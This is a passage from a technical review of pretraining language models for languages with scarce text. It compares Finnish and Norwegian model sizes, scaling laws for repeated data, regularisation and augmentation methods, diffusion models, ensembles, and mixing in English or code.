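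The same researchers compared the models' writing. They gave each model 50 recent Finnish headlines and 50 thesis titles and had it write five texts for each one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then compared each text with one by Poro on grammar, coherence and vocabulary. It judged every pair once in each order, and a model won only if GPT-4 picked its text both times.

| Test | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
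| Finnish perplexity per character (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| News texts that beat Poro's | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Academic texts that beat Poro's | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| FIN-bench average | 49.7 | 48.9 |

The 13B model is slightly ahead in both kinds of writing, but with 250 texts of each kind, based on only 50 titles, a difference of 4 points is also within the noise. So the test does not support the claim that the larger model writes worse Finnish, though it does not prove that it writes better.

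FIN-bench is a poor measure of Finnish. Llama 33B, trained mainly on English, scored 53.4, more than either Finnish model, yet its news texts beat Poro's only 2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for computer code, scored 45.6, only about 3 points below the 13B, although its perplexity on Finnish sentences was high, at 3.83. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues suggested that multiple-choice questions translated from English may be a poor measure of a model's command of Finnish. A fall of 0.8 points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows Finnish less well.

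### What the laws predict for the two sizes

The effective-data formula, with k = 15, treats 7.9 passes over 38 billion tokens as equivalent to about 248 billion fresh tokens for both the 8B and the 13B. That is 52 billion fewer than the 300 billion tokens processed. The shortfall raises the text term of the refitted Chinchilla law by 7%, which adds about 0.01 to the loss of both models, so the larger model should come out ahead.

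Muennighoff and colleagues' discount for surplus parameters doesn't change this. It reduces the 8B to about 6.2 billion effective parameters and the 13B to about 8.8 billion. The developers of the Finnish models cited this work to explain the reversal they saw, but its scaling law cannot produce one.

Under the penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues, repetition can raise the larger model's loss more, because the penalty grows with model size. The table shows how much different versions of the laws add to each model's loss. The last column takes the difference between the two models and subtracts the 0.032 that the 13B saves through its size, so a negative number means that the 13B should have the lower loss.

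| Law | Loss added, 8B | Loss added, 13B | Net change from choosing the 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.032 |
| Simplest penalty, constant from the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.007 | −0.029 |
| Simplest penalty, constant from the runs of Lovelace and colleagues | 0.031 | 0.056 | −0.008 |
| Four-constant penalty | 0.144 | 0.311 | +0.135 |

The first three versions predict a lower loss for the 13B, though the third does so only narrowly. The four-constant penalty, which fitted the small English runs best, predicts a loss 0.135 higher for the 13B. A difference that large would have been obvious on the validation curves, but the 13B had the lowest loss of all seven models. The prediction fails, probably because the Finnish corpus is nearly 50 times as large as any in the repeated runs used to fit the penalty.

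In the newer fit by Chai and Xiong, the repetition variable z is about 1.4 for the 8B model and 2.4 for the 13B, which gives extra losses of 0.028 and 0.052 bits per byte. Repetition therefore adds 0.024 more loss for the 13B than for the 8B, while the 13B's larger size lowers its loss by only about 0.01 according to the refitted Chinchilla law. This fit would also put the 13B slightly behind, but on the Flores sentences it was ahead by roughly 0.014 bits per byte.

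Their critical number of passes is about 6.5 for the 8B and 5.7 for the 13B. Both models made 7.9 passes, so by this estimate the repeats were worth less than half as much as fresh text, compared with 80% under the effective-data formula. Their formula for the number of passes with the lowest loss gives about 10 for the 8B and 8 for the 13B. By that formula, the 13B stopped at about the right point and the 8B could have continued a little longer.

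All of these figures are extrapolations, because the 13B model is 37 times larger than any model used to estimate z and the critical number of passes, and nearly 7 times larger than any used to estimate the best number of passes. The measured losses suggest that the harsher penalties overstate the harm at this scale. They don't show that repetition did no harm, since no 13B model was trained on 300 billion unrepeated Finnish tokens for comparison.

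The 13B looks like a poor use of computation. Training it took about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, 1.8 times as many as the 8B, and it needs more computation to run. It improved perplexity by only about 1% and showed no clear gain on the tests. With the computation used for the 8B, a 13B could have made about 4.5 passes over the text. In Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens, a larger model trained for four passes reached a lower loss than a smaller one trained for eight. The estimated limit near 10 billion parameters therefore depends on the choice to train every model for eight passes.

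### The Norwegian model with 23 billion parameters

The second case is Norwegian. *NLEBench+NorGLM* (2023) presents a Norwegian test set and compares several models, including NorGPT models with 369 million, 3 billion and 23 billion parameters. According to Samuel and colleagues, NorGPT-23B did not outperform the 3-billion-parameter models. They cite this result and the Finnish drop to support keeping their own Norwegian model at 11.4 billion parameters.

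Repetition is only one possible reason for this. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 23-billion-parameter model needs 460 billion tokens. Samuel and colleagues gathered roughly 29 billion Norwegian tokens, so reaching that total would take about 16 passes. Either undertraining from stopping early or heavy repetition from continuing could hold a 23B model back to the level of a much smaller one, and comparing final scores does not show which is responsible.

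The 3-billion-parameter models are also a weak baseline. Samuel and colleagues tested NorGPT-3B on tasks written by native speakers. It scored 49.7 on sentence-level sentiment analysis, compared with 48.5 for guessing. On a reading test that requires finding the answer to a question in a passage, it scored 3.0, compared with 48.4 for Viking-7B, a model for the Nordic languages. If the largest model of the family could not beat NorGPT-3B, the cause may be the text or training method that the models shared, rather than the number of passes.

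NorGPT-23B also took far more time and energy to run than NorGPT-3B. For one job of about 61,000 examples on four graphics processors, *NLEBench+NorGLM* reports 307 hours and 581 kilowatt-hours for NorGPT-23B, against 9 hours and 17 kilowatt-hours for NorGPT-3B. Users are therefore worse off with a larger model that only matches a smaller one, whether or not repetition is the reason it does no better.

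Another pair of models in the tests by Samuel and colleagues offers some support for the idea that a shortage of text held the Finnish 13B back. Viking-7B and Viking-13B are close in size to the two Finnish models and come from the Finnish team, which, as Luukkonen explains, added other Nordic languages to its training mixture. This mixture held more fresh text, and Viking-13B scored higher than Viking-7B on 15 of 17 Norwegian tests, tied on one and lost on one. The Finnish 13B was ahead of the smaller Finnish model on six tasks and behind on five. But the tests and languages differ, and the Norwegian tests may separate models better than FIN-bench does.

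### The experiment that would settle it

The Finnish and Norwegian comparisons varied the size of the model but not the text. To find out whether repetition harms a larger model more, a developer has to vary both. That takes four runs, in which a smaller and a larger model are each trained once on fresh text and once on repeated text, with the same number of training tokens. If the larger model does better on fresh text and worse on repeated text, the explanation from 2023 is right. If it does better by the same margin on both, repetition affected it no more than the smaller model, and the FIN-bench drop was noise.

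At full size, this experiment would need 300 billion tokens of unrepeated text. The Finnish web collections hold less than that, so the developer would have to run it in English or another language with enough text. The four runs would take about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, three times as many as training the original 13B model.

A version of the experiment at one tenth of the size could use Finnish. The models would have 750 million and 1.33 billion parameters, and the repeated corpus would have 3.8 billion tokens, the same number of unique tokens per parameter as in the original models. Each run would process 30 billion tokens. HPLT 3.0 has 73 billion tokens of Finnish, enough for the fresh runs. Doing all four runs three times, with different random seeds, would take about 9% of the computation used for the original 13B. The weakness is that increasing model size helps more at small sizes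 than at large ones, so the 1.33-billion-parameter model could stay ahead under repetition even if a 13B would not.

A fifth run, the most useful one for a developer with a fixed budget, would train the larger model on the repeated corpus for about 4.5 passes, which takes as much computation as eight passes with the smaller model. If the larger model performed better, the right response to the Finnish result would have been to keep the larger model and make fewer passes.

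The comparison should rest mainly on loss on held-out text, after removing any passage that also appears in the training set, because a test such as FIN-bench would need about 34,000 independent questions, nine times as many as it has, before a 0.8-point gap was twice its standard error.

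## Training settings that reduce the harm of repetition

Two models of the same size, trained for the same number of passes over the text, can overfit by very different amounts if their training settings differ. A developer who has already chosen a model size and a number of passes can therefore still reduce the harm from repetition by adjusting the other settings.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models trained on English text, with a few tests on code. The exception is random re-tokenization, which researchers have tried on Kiswahili and isiXhosa, but only in models that do not generate text.

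### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm, a step changes a parameter w to:

w − h × (g + λ × w)

Weight decay shrinks every parameter at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, λ. A pattern that occurs in batch after batch, such as a common case ending, keeps reinforcing the parameters that encode it. A particular sentence appears only once per pass through the data, so what the model has stored about it fades between passes. At a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that gets no further reinforcement takes about 6,900 steps to halve with the standard λ of 0.1, and about 220 with a λ of 3.2.

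In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of English web text to see how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. With standard weight decay, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes over the text. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size.

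| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Passes | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.7 | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.3 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |

The often quoted weight decay of 30 times standard practice applies to the two largest models, and the smallest needed 8 times. The product of λ and the peak learning rate, in the last column, varies much less than λ alone, so a weight decay copied from another project is of little use without that project's learning rate.

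After this tuning, every increase in model size lowered the loss, which followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The standard recipe never got below about 3.75, and it would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model. The drawback is that the tuning is laborious. Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time until no single change helped, and repeated this for each model size.

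Strong weight decay also slows the learning of useful patterns. Lovelace and colleagues trained the same grid of models with weight decay of 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger setting cut the overfitting coefficient in their penalty law by about 70%, but it gave a higher loss after a single pass at every compute budget. It reduces the loss from repetition by roughly 0.7 × P × (R − 1) × N/U, where P is the coefficient at the standard setting, so strong decay is better overall once this reduction exceeds the extra single-pass loss. They predicted the budget at which this happens, then trained the best model for each setting according to their law. The table gives the perplexity of each model.

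| Unique tokens | Predicted crossover (operations) | Budget (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 (350 million, 6 passes) | 22.93 (350 million, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 (700 million, 5 passes) | 21.66 (550 million, 6 passes) |
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 (3 billion, 2 passes) | 20.34 (1 billion, 6 passes) |
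| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 (700 million, 5 passes) | 18.75 (830 million, 4 passes) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 (5 billion, 2 passes) | 16.63 (2.5 billion, 4 passes) |

The two settings performed similarly at the predicted crossover but very differently at three times that budget. With 250 million tokens, doubling the computation from 5 × 10^18 made the model slightly worse under standard decay, while under strong decay the model was still improving. Lovelace and colleagues also tried decay values of 0.5 and 3.0, and found that the best value rises with the compute budget and with the scarcity of text.

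In these runs, the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter was between 5 and 7 at the crossover, which is a rough guide for other projects. The ratio for the Finnish 13B model was about 2.4, so weight decay of 1.0 might well have made it worse, though a smaller increase could have helped. The ratio for the Basque models that Oepen and colleagues trained for 31 passes was about 20, far into the range where strong decay should work better.

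The other standard remedy is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The standard model averaged 46.8% on six English benchmarks. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 gave 50.0%, and 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave 51.3%. A dropout rate of 50% was too high. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information across positions, stopped the validation loss from rising but improved the benchmark scores little. Muennighoff and colleagues had used 10% dropout throughout, which may partly explain why repetition harmed their models less than those of later groups.

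### Batch size

Each parameter update averages over a batch of text, so smaller batches give noisier updates. This noise is usually a drawback in a single pass, but when the text is repeated, it makes it harder for the model to fit the same sentences exactly.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports a large effect from batch size. Min trained three models on 1 billion English tokens, with batches of 16 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, and retuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The loss was lowest at about 64 sequences for all three models. Published recipes for models of this size use 512 to 2,048 sequences.

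| Parameters | Best loss, batch of 512 | Best loss, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the model's size from 474 million parameters gained 0.116 with the small batch but almost nothing with the large one. With the small batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 20 passes over the text instead of 8, and the 153-million-parameter model for 112 instead of 40.

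The training curves show why neither extreme works. With a batch of 512, the model takes few steps per pass, so it lags behind the model trained with a batch of 64 early on. Later it overfits, as its training loss falls below that of the batch-64 model while its validation loss stays higher. A batch of 16 also leads to overfitting, because the model takes four times as many steps as with a batch of 64 and eventually fits the training text too closely.

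Batch size also changes how much weight decay a model needs. With batches of 64 sequences, a weight decay of 0.3 was best for a single pass and remained best through all 20 passes. Large batches needed more. Kim and colleagues needed 1.6 for a model with about the same ratio of text to parameters, but they showed the model identical sequences in the same order on every pass, which increases overfitting. A developer who first switches to small batches and varies the sequences and their order between passes may therefore need much less weight decay than the 30-fold figure suggests.

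### The order and packing of the text

Training software usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. When the text repeats, the software can reuse the same batches on each pass, shuffle the sequences into new batches, or shuffle the documents and pack them into new sequences. Repacking gives each document new neighbours and new cutting points, so the model cannot learn that one article always follows another.

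Min compared the three methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then changed how the embeddings were handled. A model has an embedding table for its input and an output table that turns its final state into a score for each possible next token. A developer can keep the two tables separate or use one shared table, and can apply weight decay to them or exempt them. The results table gives the best loss, with the pass at which the model reached it in brackets.

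| Treatment of the repeated text | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences, same order | 3.011 (16) | 3.205 (8) |
| Sequences shuffled on each pass | 2.977 (20) | 3.124 (8) |
| Documents repacked on each pass | 2.971 (24) | 3.064 (24) |
| Repacked, separate embeddings with weight decay | 2.951 (32) | 3.050 (28) |
| Repacked, shared embeddings with weight decay | 2.946 (32) | 3.030 (28) |

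Sharing the table without weight decay made almost no difference, so most of the improvement comes from the decay. With these changes and the smaller batch, the model performed best after 32 passes instead of 8, and its lowest loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946, a 16% reduction in perplexity. Repacking adds almost no computation and helped most at the large batch size, so it is the obvious first change for a team that cannot use small batches.

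Training software often stores a corpus as a series of large files, or shards, and repeating each shard several times before moving to the next does serious damage. Chai and Xiong compared this order with going through all the shards once per pass, using models of 59 to 511 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens. The token counts were identical, but repeating shards back to back raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The model probably memorises each shard while training on it, then partly forgets it while training on the rest. A mistake in a data-loading script can easily cause this back-to-back repetition.

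Reshuffling the order of the shards on each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Min's gains from shuffling sequences are similarly small, at roughly 0.01 bits per byte for the small batch and 0.03 for the large one, assuming about 4.5 bytes per token.

### What small batches cost in time

Training with small batches takes longer, even for a team with plenty of processors. Software can split a batch across processors, but each step has to wait for the one before. With 64 sequences per batch, one pass over 1 billion tokens takes about 3,800 steps, so 32 passes take about 122,000. Eight passes with 512 sequences per batch take about 3,800 steps. The 32-pass run produces the better model, but it processes four times as many tokens and needs 32 times as many steps.

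Min extrapolated to an extreme case. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion unique tokens would do best with about 214 passes over the data and a batch size of 1,536. Training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. This extrapolation is only an illustration, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters.

Training time is much less of a problem for smaller languages. Training the Finnish models on 300 billion tokens would take about 1.1 million steps at a batch size of 64, or 13 days if each step took one second. The best batch size for a corpus of that size is also likely to be larger than 64, because the best batch size in Min's experiments grew as the unique text increased from 0.33 to 3 billion tokens.

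The best batch size depends on how long the model can train. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss when there was time for only about 8,000 steps, but a small batch on 16 processors did better when there was time for 32,000. A team with a deadline may therefore get a better model by leaving some of its processors idle. Min also tried several ways of getting the benefit of small batches while using large ones, including adding noise to the adjustments, but none gave a consistent improvement.

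### Altered views of the same text

Augmentation changes the text itself, whereas repacking changes only what surrounds a document, so with augmentation the model rarely trains on exactly the same prediction problem twice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested several kinds on a 150-million-parameter model with only 75 million tokens of English web text, or half a token per parameter. They augmented the text only during training and used ordinary text for testing.

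| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a blank | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Present half of the texts backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move a middle section to the end of the text | 3.947 | 16 |
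| Random tokens (15%) and predicting ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Random tokens (5%), backwards texts and predicting ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Replacing some tokens with random ones works better than replacing them with blanks, probably because the model has to work out from the context which tokens are wrong. Moving the middle of a text to the end lowered the loss slightly but did not delay overfitting.

The methods can also interfere with each other. Predicting several tokens ahead depends on an intact context, and having 15% random tokens in that context removed most of the benefit. At 5%, combining all three methods gave the best result. This combination took 68 passes to reach its lowest loss, four times the computation of the plain model. It raised the average score on five benchmarks from 41.0% to 42.9%, but the scores of models this small are too erratic to rank the methods reliably.

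These gains are probably larger than a developer with well-chosen settings would see, because Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the standard value. Xu and colleagues added a similar method to models that already had strong, tuned weight decay. Each training step computes the usual loss on the original text and a second loss on a copy with random tokens blanked out. The copy needs its own run through the network, which roughly doubles the computation per step. On 100 million tokens, the improvement was only 0.006 for a model of 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one of 1.4 billion. With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

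Xu and colleagues also report that training with blanked copies raised their largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. However, guessing would score 50%, so the improvement in validation loss is more reliable evidence. That improvement came mostly where the preceding text was unusual, such as text with rare names, mixed scripts or broken words.

### Random re-tokenization

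A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) dropout makes it skip a small random share of the merges, so the model has to predict a different series of tokens when the same text is repeated. For example, the Finnish word "taloissa" ("in the houses") might be one token on the first pass and "talo" followed by "issa" on the next.

Chai and Xiong trained English models of 45 million parameters with 5% dropout and compared them with models that always used the normal split.

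| Passes | Change in loss from re-tokenization (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Re-tokenization hurts results when there is little repetition and helps once the model has started to overfit. Returning to the normal tokenization for the last fifth of training improved results at up to four passes but worsened them at 16. Skipping merges also produces more tokens from the same text, which adds computation. These runs had no weight decay, so the gain from re-tokenization at 16 passes is probably larger than it would be in a well-regularised run.

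The test on smaller languages used a different kind of model, BERT, which learns by filling in missing words and is used mainly to classify or label text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) trained BERT models on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text in English, German, French, Spanish, Kiswahili or isiXhosa, or on 1 gigabyte of English plus 100 megabytes of another language. They then tuned each model on tasks such as recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results of ten tuning runs per task.

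Models generally did best with re-tokenization in both pretraining and tuning, and the gain was largest with 100 megabytes of text. Kiswahili showed the same pattern as the larger languages. Using re-tokenization only during tuning sometimes did worse than not using it at all, apparently because the unfamiliar splits first appear when there are few examples to learn from. Visser and colleagues mention an earlier Polish study that used about 1.7 billion tokens and found no significant gain, which fits the idea that the method mainly helps when text is very scarce.

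This study trained on 100 megabytes of text, roughly 22 million tokens, for 500,000 steps, with batches of 512 sequences of up to 128 tokens. If the sequences were full, the model went through the text about 1,500 times. The results support re-tokenization as a remedy for heavy repetition in a small language, but they give no evidence about a text-generating model trained for only four or eight passes.

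Visser and colleagues tested whether random splits help a model learn how words are built by sometimes falling on the boundaries between a stem and its endings, which would matter for languages with many word endings. In German, French, Spanish and English, the average match with true boundaries improved only modestly, and many of the best splits appeared less than 5% of the time. Deliberately showing the model these splits during tuning gave gains of about 0.4% to 0.6% without re-tokenization in pretraining, and 0.1% with it. These gains are small, and the researchers did not measure the effect for isiXhosa, where words contain many more parts.

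### Diffusion language models

A more radical step is to replace next-token prediction with masked diffusion. A masked diffusion language model trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, from almost none to all of them, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. Each pass over the training data hides different tokens, so repeated text is augmented automatically. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

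Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary next-token models on 25 to 100 million tokens of English web text. The ordinary models were better with little computation, but with more passes they began to overfit and the diffusion models overtook them. On 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at 50 passes and the diffusion models at 500, the highest number tested in that comparison. The researchers estimated the constant k in the effective-data formula at about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for ordinary models. The best diffusion model also scored higher on language tasks. However, earlier studies found that diffusion models trained with a single pass need up to 16 times as much computation as ordinary models to reach the same loss.

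Both kinds of model in this comparison were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, which is too low for ordinary models under heavy repetition. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, first with that setting and then with strong weight decay.

| Model | Loss, weight decay 0.1 | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
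| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion models did clearly better than ordinary models with the standard weight decay, but the two were about equal with strong weight decay. The same happened with 140 million and 664 million parameters. The comparison is slightly unfair to diffusion, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound, so its true loss may be lower, and because Xu and colleagues had tuned the weight decay for the ordinary models.

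Results from Gao and colleagues' models, trained for 120 passes, support the same conclusion. A diffusion model scored 48.1% on the six benchmarks, an ordinary model trained with randomly hidden input tokens scored 48.0%, and the standard model scored 46.8%. Hiding tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of diffusion's advantage over the standard model. Ordinary models with dropout or stronger weight decay scored higher than both the diffusion model and the one with hidden tokens. A developer with a small corpus has little reason to accept diffusion's extra computation or less mature software before trying those two settings.

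### Ensembles and distillation

Once a single model stops improving, a developer with spare computation can train several on the same text from different random starts and combine them into an ensemble. At each position, the ensemble averages the scores that the models give to every possible next token. The models learn the same things about the language but pick up different chance patterns from the training text, so averaging cancels some of their errors.

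Kim and colleagues found that ensembling lowers the loss further than making one model bigger. On their 200 million tokens, a single 300-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay had a loss of 3.57, and they estimated that a single model of any size could not get below 3.43. An ensemble of three models beat that limit, and an ensemble of eight reached 3.32. Their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, reached a loss that the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match. Their larger figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

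The best training settings for a model in an ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. Kim and colleagues got better results from ensembles with about twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay, so that each model overfitted a little more. This makes sense if averaging removes most of what the individual models memorise.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times the computation of one model to train and to run, which rules out most products. Distillation removes the extra computation at run time. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble write new text without any prompt, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the computation to run. Even when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student, the student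 about matched the estimated limit of 3.43.

Distillation carries a particular risk in a smaller language, because the student learns from text written by the teachers. Teachers trained on a few hundred million tokens may make grammatical errors that the student would learn, and loss on ordinary text may not reveal them. Kim and colleagues avoided a decline in quality by keeping the real text in the mixture, but they tested only English. As with rephrased text, native speakers should check samples before training.

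Ensembles also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on English mathematical text. One model that made several passes over 4 billion tokens averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. Stronger weight decay did not help there, so the settings that help a model trained from scratch may not help one that has already been trained on a lot of other text.

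## Mixing in a larger language or code

Better settings let a developer repeat a small corpus more times, but they add no new text. The developer can also fill most of the training run with fresh text, such as English, a related language or computer code, and repeat only the text in the target language.

### Only the target language repeats

In a mixed run, the number of passes over the target language is:

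r = h × D / U

D is the total number of training tokens, U is the number of unique tokens in the target language, and h is the share of training tokens in that language. When h is 1, this is the ordinary number of passes, R.

The Basque models that Oepen and colleagues trained processed 100 billion tokens from a 3.2-billion-token corpus, or 31 passes. If Basque had supplied a fifth of the tokens and English the rest, the model would have processed 20 billion Basque tokens in 6.25 passes. To keep Basque to four passes, the developer would set its share, h, to 4 × 3.2 / 100, or 12.8%. The English text would not repeat, since the open collections hold trillions of English tokens.

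By the same formula, r passes at a share h take r × U / h training tokens. Four passes over the Basque text take 12.8 billion tokens without mixing, but 100 billion at a share of 12.8%, which is nearly eight times the computation. Mixing is worthwhile only if the model learns something from the other 87% of the tokens that it can use in Basque. It can carry over facts, names and patterns of reasoning from English, but it has to learn Basque word endings from the Basque text.

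### Poro 34B, a Finnish model trained mostly on English and code

In 2024, Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues trained Poro 34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, to overcome the shortage of text that seemed to limit the Finnish models of 2023. They reused the Finnish corpus without the e-books and periodicals that copyright prevented them from sharing, which left 32 billion tokens. Following the four-pass rule, they set the Finnish share so that the model would make four passes over this text in a run of 1 trillion tokens.

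| Source | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 542 billion | 1 | 54% |
| Computer code | 208 billion | 1.5 | 31% |
| Finnish | 32 billion | 4 | 13% |
| English–Finnish translation pairs | 8 billion | 1 | 1% |

Poro scored 66.28 on FIN-bench, nearly 17 points above the best of the Finnish-only models. It was already ahead at its first test, after 100 billion tokens of training. If the sources were evenly mixed throughout training, Poro had processed about 13 billion Finnish tokens by then, less than half a pass through the Finnish data. The Finnish-only model had processed 300 billion.

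This comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing. Poro has 4.5 times as many parameters as the Finnish model it beat. Its full training run used about 15 times as much computation, and it had already used about 1.5 times as much by the first test. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues also did not have the resources to train versions without the code or the translation pairs, so the contribution of each source is unknown.

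What a model learns from English also helps it on FIN-bench, since English-centred models score well there. On tests of Finnish itself, Poro's lead was much smaller or disappeared. Its perplexity per character on Finnish sentences was 1.89, compared with 1.92 for the Finnish 13B. When GPT-4 compared the two models' writing, Poro won 34% of the news pairs and 40% of the academic ones, fewer than the 13B in both. Poro therefore wrote Finnish about as well as the Finnish-only models, or slightly worse, after processing less than half as much Finnish, and it did much better on questions that test knowledge and reasoning.

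Poro also kept most of the abilities of an English model. It averaged 50.6 on six English benchmarks, while two models of similar size trained on 1 trillion mainly English tokens scored 49.9 and 52.6.

### Mixing against tuning on 200 million Arabic tokens

Jeha and colleagues provide better evidence because their experiment changes one thing at a time. They cut the Arabic part of FineWeb2 to 200 million tokens to imitate a small language, and used English web text as the larger language. Over about 1,000 training runs, they compared adding English with tuning the learning rate and weight decay as remedies for repetition.

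The models had 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. The Arabic-only models could make up to 100 passes over their training text. The mixed models had a budget of 100 training tokens per parameter, excluding the embedding table, or 97 billion tokens for the largest model. Jeha and colleagues fully tuned the settings at 150 million parameters. For larger models, they either adjusted those settings with a standard rescaling rule or tuned them again at each size. The table gives the best Arabic validation loss.

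| Parameters | Arabic only, transferred settings | Arabic only, tuned | With English, transferred settings | With English, tuned | Best Arabic share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3.372 | 3.372 | 3.372 | 3.372 | 100% |
| 380 million | 3.209 | 3.169 | 3.027 | 3.025 | 33% |
| 600 million | 3.144 | 3.116 | 2.870 | 2.856 | 14% |
| 1.43 billion | 3.089 | 2.995 | 2.692 | 2.678 | 10% |

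Adding English lowered the largest model's loss by 12.9%, while tuning alone lowered it by 3.1%. With English already in the mixture, tuning lowered the loss by less than 1%. The benefit of English grew with model size because larger models overfit sooner. The smallest model gained nothing, because it could make many passes over the Arabic text without overfitting.

The 12.9% gain and the 10% Arabic share come from different runs. The largest model did best with 21% Arabic under transferred settings, and with 10% only after tuning. The loss is nearly flat between 10% and 20% Arabic, so a developer does not need to find the exact best share.

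Adding English also let the model benefit from more repetition. With transferred settings, the largest Arabic-only model reached its lowest loss after 7 passes, and the mixed model after 77. After tuning, the Arabic-only model reached it after 23 passes and the mixed model after 50. The mixed models needed less weight decay. At 600 million parameters, the best value was 2.5 for Arabic alone and 0.25 with English.

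The design favours mixing in two ways. First, the largest mixed model had processed about 75 billion tokens at its best point, more than 50 times as many as the Arabic-only model had at its own. Jeha and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they treated Arabic text as the scarce resource, and more computation would not have helped the Arabic-only model, whose loss was already rising. Second, they tuned only two settings. Min's changes to batch size, packing and embeddings lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.7%, though on a corpus five times larger. Good settings can therefore help more than the 3.1% suggests, but probably less than English did here.

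### What English is worth, and why loss understates it

Jeha and colleagues expressed these gains as the amount of Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match a mixed one that had 200 million tokens. To estimate this, they trained Arabic-only models on 25 million to 2 billion unique tokens and fitted a curve to the results. They did this for validation loss and for accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions that they machine-translated into Arabic.

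| Parameters | Multiplier on loss | Multiplier on ARC Easy | Multiplier on ARC Easy, mixed model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 600 million | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 1.43 billion | 3.2 | 8.1 | 13.4 |

Judged by loss, mixing was worth two to three times the unique text. Judged by the benchmark, it was worth 2 to 13 times.

The two measures differ because they depend on different kinds of knowledge. Validation loss averages over every token of unseen Arabic web text, and most of those tokens depend on grammar, common phrases and the style of Arabic web pages. English helps with these only indirectly, by slowing the memorisation of particular sentences. Few tokens depend on scientific facts, so learning many such facts hardly changes the average. Science test questions almost all depend on such facts, and 200 million tokens of Arabic contain few of the ones needed,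 so the model learns them from the English text.

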